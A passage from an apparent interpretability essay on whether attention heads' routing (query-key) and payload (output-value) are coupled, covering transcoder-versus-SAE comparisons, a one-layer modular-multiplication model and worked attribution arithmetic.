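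They also trained models on real text, with a learning rate for queries and keys 20 to 100 times the ordinary one. The table compares this with ordinary training. The last column gives the share of texts in which the model put much of its attention on words that people had marked as relevant.

| Task | Test performance | Texts with concentrated attention |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 56.1 → 56.9 | 13% → 43% |
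| Subject-verb agreement | 92.4 → 93.4 | 42% → 77% |
| Detecting hate speech | 55.7 → 56.9 | 0% → 44% |

Attention changed even though performance hardly did, so the way a trained model divides work between routing and payload may reflect the training settings as much as the task. Rescaling queries and keys can leave W_QK unchanged, but here the query-key and output-value products differ between models that perform about equally well. The formulas apply only to the idealized one-layer case, whereas the question-answering model had six layers.

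### Do features and their movement belong together?

If training had produced unrelated rules for routing and payload, we could find the features a model moves without considering how it moves them. Jermyn and colleagues tested this with multitoken transcoders, which learn features together with the attention patterns that carry them. They compared the transcoders' features with those of an SAE, which learns from single positions without information about movement.

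In one comparison, Jermyn and colleagues carried each SAE feature through whichever head moved it most in a given text. This put the SAE at a disadvantage, because transcoder features can combine heads, but it also let the SAE use a different head in each text, which a transcoder can't do. The transcoder features looked somewhat cleaner and easier to interpret. Jermyn and colleagues regard this as weak evidence of coupling, and they had not tried moving the SAE features through all heads.

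The other comparison restricted both methods to one fixed head per feature. The researchers trained an SAE as usual and added a second decoder that learned to predict the attention output from the SAE's features without influencing which features the SAE learned. The resulting features were much harder to interpret than those of a one-head transcoder, and many attended broadly or responded to unrelated things.

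The numerical results were more mixed. The SAE-based version did somewhat better when very few features were active and the error was high, but elsewhere it did about as well or substantially worse. Jermyn and colleagues conclude that routing and payload are "likely coupled" and that researchers should study them together.

This conclusion is reasonable, but the result has a second possible explanation. An SAE has to reproduce everything at a position, including information that no head moves, while a transcoder can ignore whatever attention doesn't use. Some of the transcoder's advantage could therefore come from learning what information heads move, even if that information were unrelated to where they move it. A baseline trained only on the information that heads transfer would help distinguish these explanations.

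The line-width head is a more direct example of coupling, because the three clusters that Luger and colleagues found in its queries and keys also appear in its outputs. When the head matches one part of a year with another, it also writes something specific to years. Listing the three routing rules and three payloads without pairing them would leave out part of what the head does.

### A small model that multiplies

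Routing and payload might separate more cleanly in a model trained on one mathematical task. In *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026) trained a one-layer transformer to multiply two numbers, a and b, and give the remainder after division by 165. The input tokens are a, b and an equals sign, and the model predicts the answer at the equals sign. Since 165 = 3 × 5 × 11, the numbers fall into eight classes according to which of these primes divide them.

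One of the four heads appears to sort numbers by class. When Chen and colleagues arranged all pairs of numbers by class, this head's attention weights formed blocks that followed the class boundaries, while the other heads showed finer patterns within each class. The sorting head's W_OV was also simple, with 4 of its 32 singular values accounting for 95 percent of the variance, and its main directions aligned with those that represent the classes. Chen and colleagues interpret this as routing by class, followed by a payload that projects the numbers into the right subspace.

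But the head doesn't choose between different places in a text. It always draws on a and b, and what varies is their proportion. The equals sign is the same in every example, so its query never changes. The score of a therefore depends only on a, and the score of b only on b. If we ignore the tiny weight on the equals sign, then

    weight on a = e^score(a) / (e^score(a) + e^score(b))

Suppose multiples of 3 have a score of ln 3 and all other numbers have a score of 0. The weight on a is 0.75 if only a is a multiple of 3, 0.25 if only b is, and 0.5 if both or neither are. The weight therefore carries some information about the classes, which the MLP layer could use along with the payload. This makes the head a less clear example of separation than it first appears, and closer to the concordance heads. Chen and colleagues describe their evidence as "only correlational" because they haven't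 yet changed either half of the head.

### What a frozen pattern hides

In the banana example, changing the color does not change the source vector. Changing the source token is more complicated because the new token has both a new key and a new value. This happens in the arithmetic example when 6 replaces 5.

Suppose we replace "banana" with "cherry" but keep "yellow", and the concordance head's weight on the fruit falls from 0.8 to 0.2 while the payload's effect on the logit of "Yes" falls from 5 to 4.

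| Version | Weight | Payload | Added to "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | 0.8 | 5 | 4.0 |
| Cherry, with the old weight | 0.8 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Cherry, with the old payload | 0.2 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Cherry | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 |

If we freeze the pattern at its value for "banana", we predict a drop of 0.8, but the actual drop is 3.2. Calculating the two changes separately and adding them gives 0.8 + 3.0 = 3.8, which is too large. The weight and the payload are multiplied together, so the share of the drop we attribute to each depends on which we update first. If we update the payload first, it accounts for 0.8 of the drop and the routing for 2.4. If we update the routing first, it accounts for 3.0 and the payload for 0.2.
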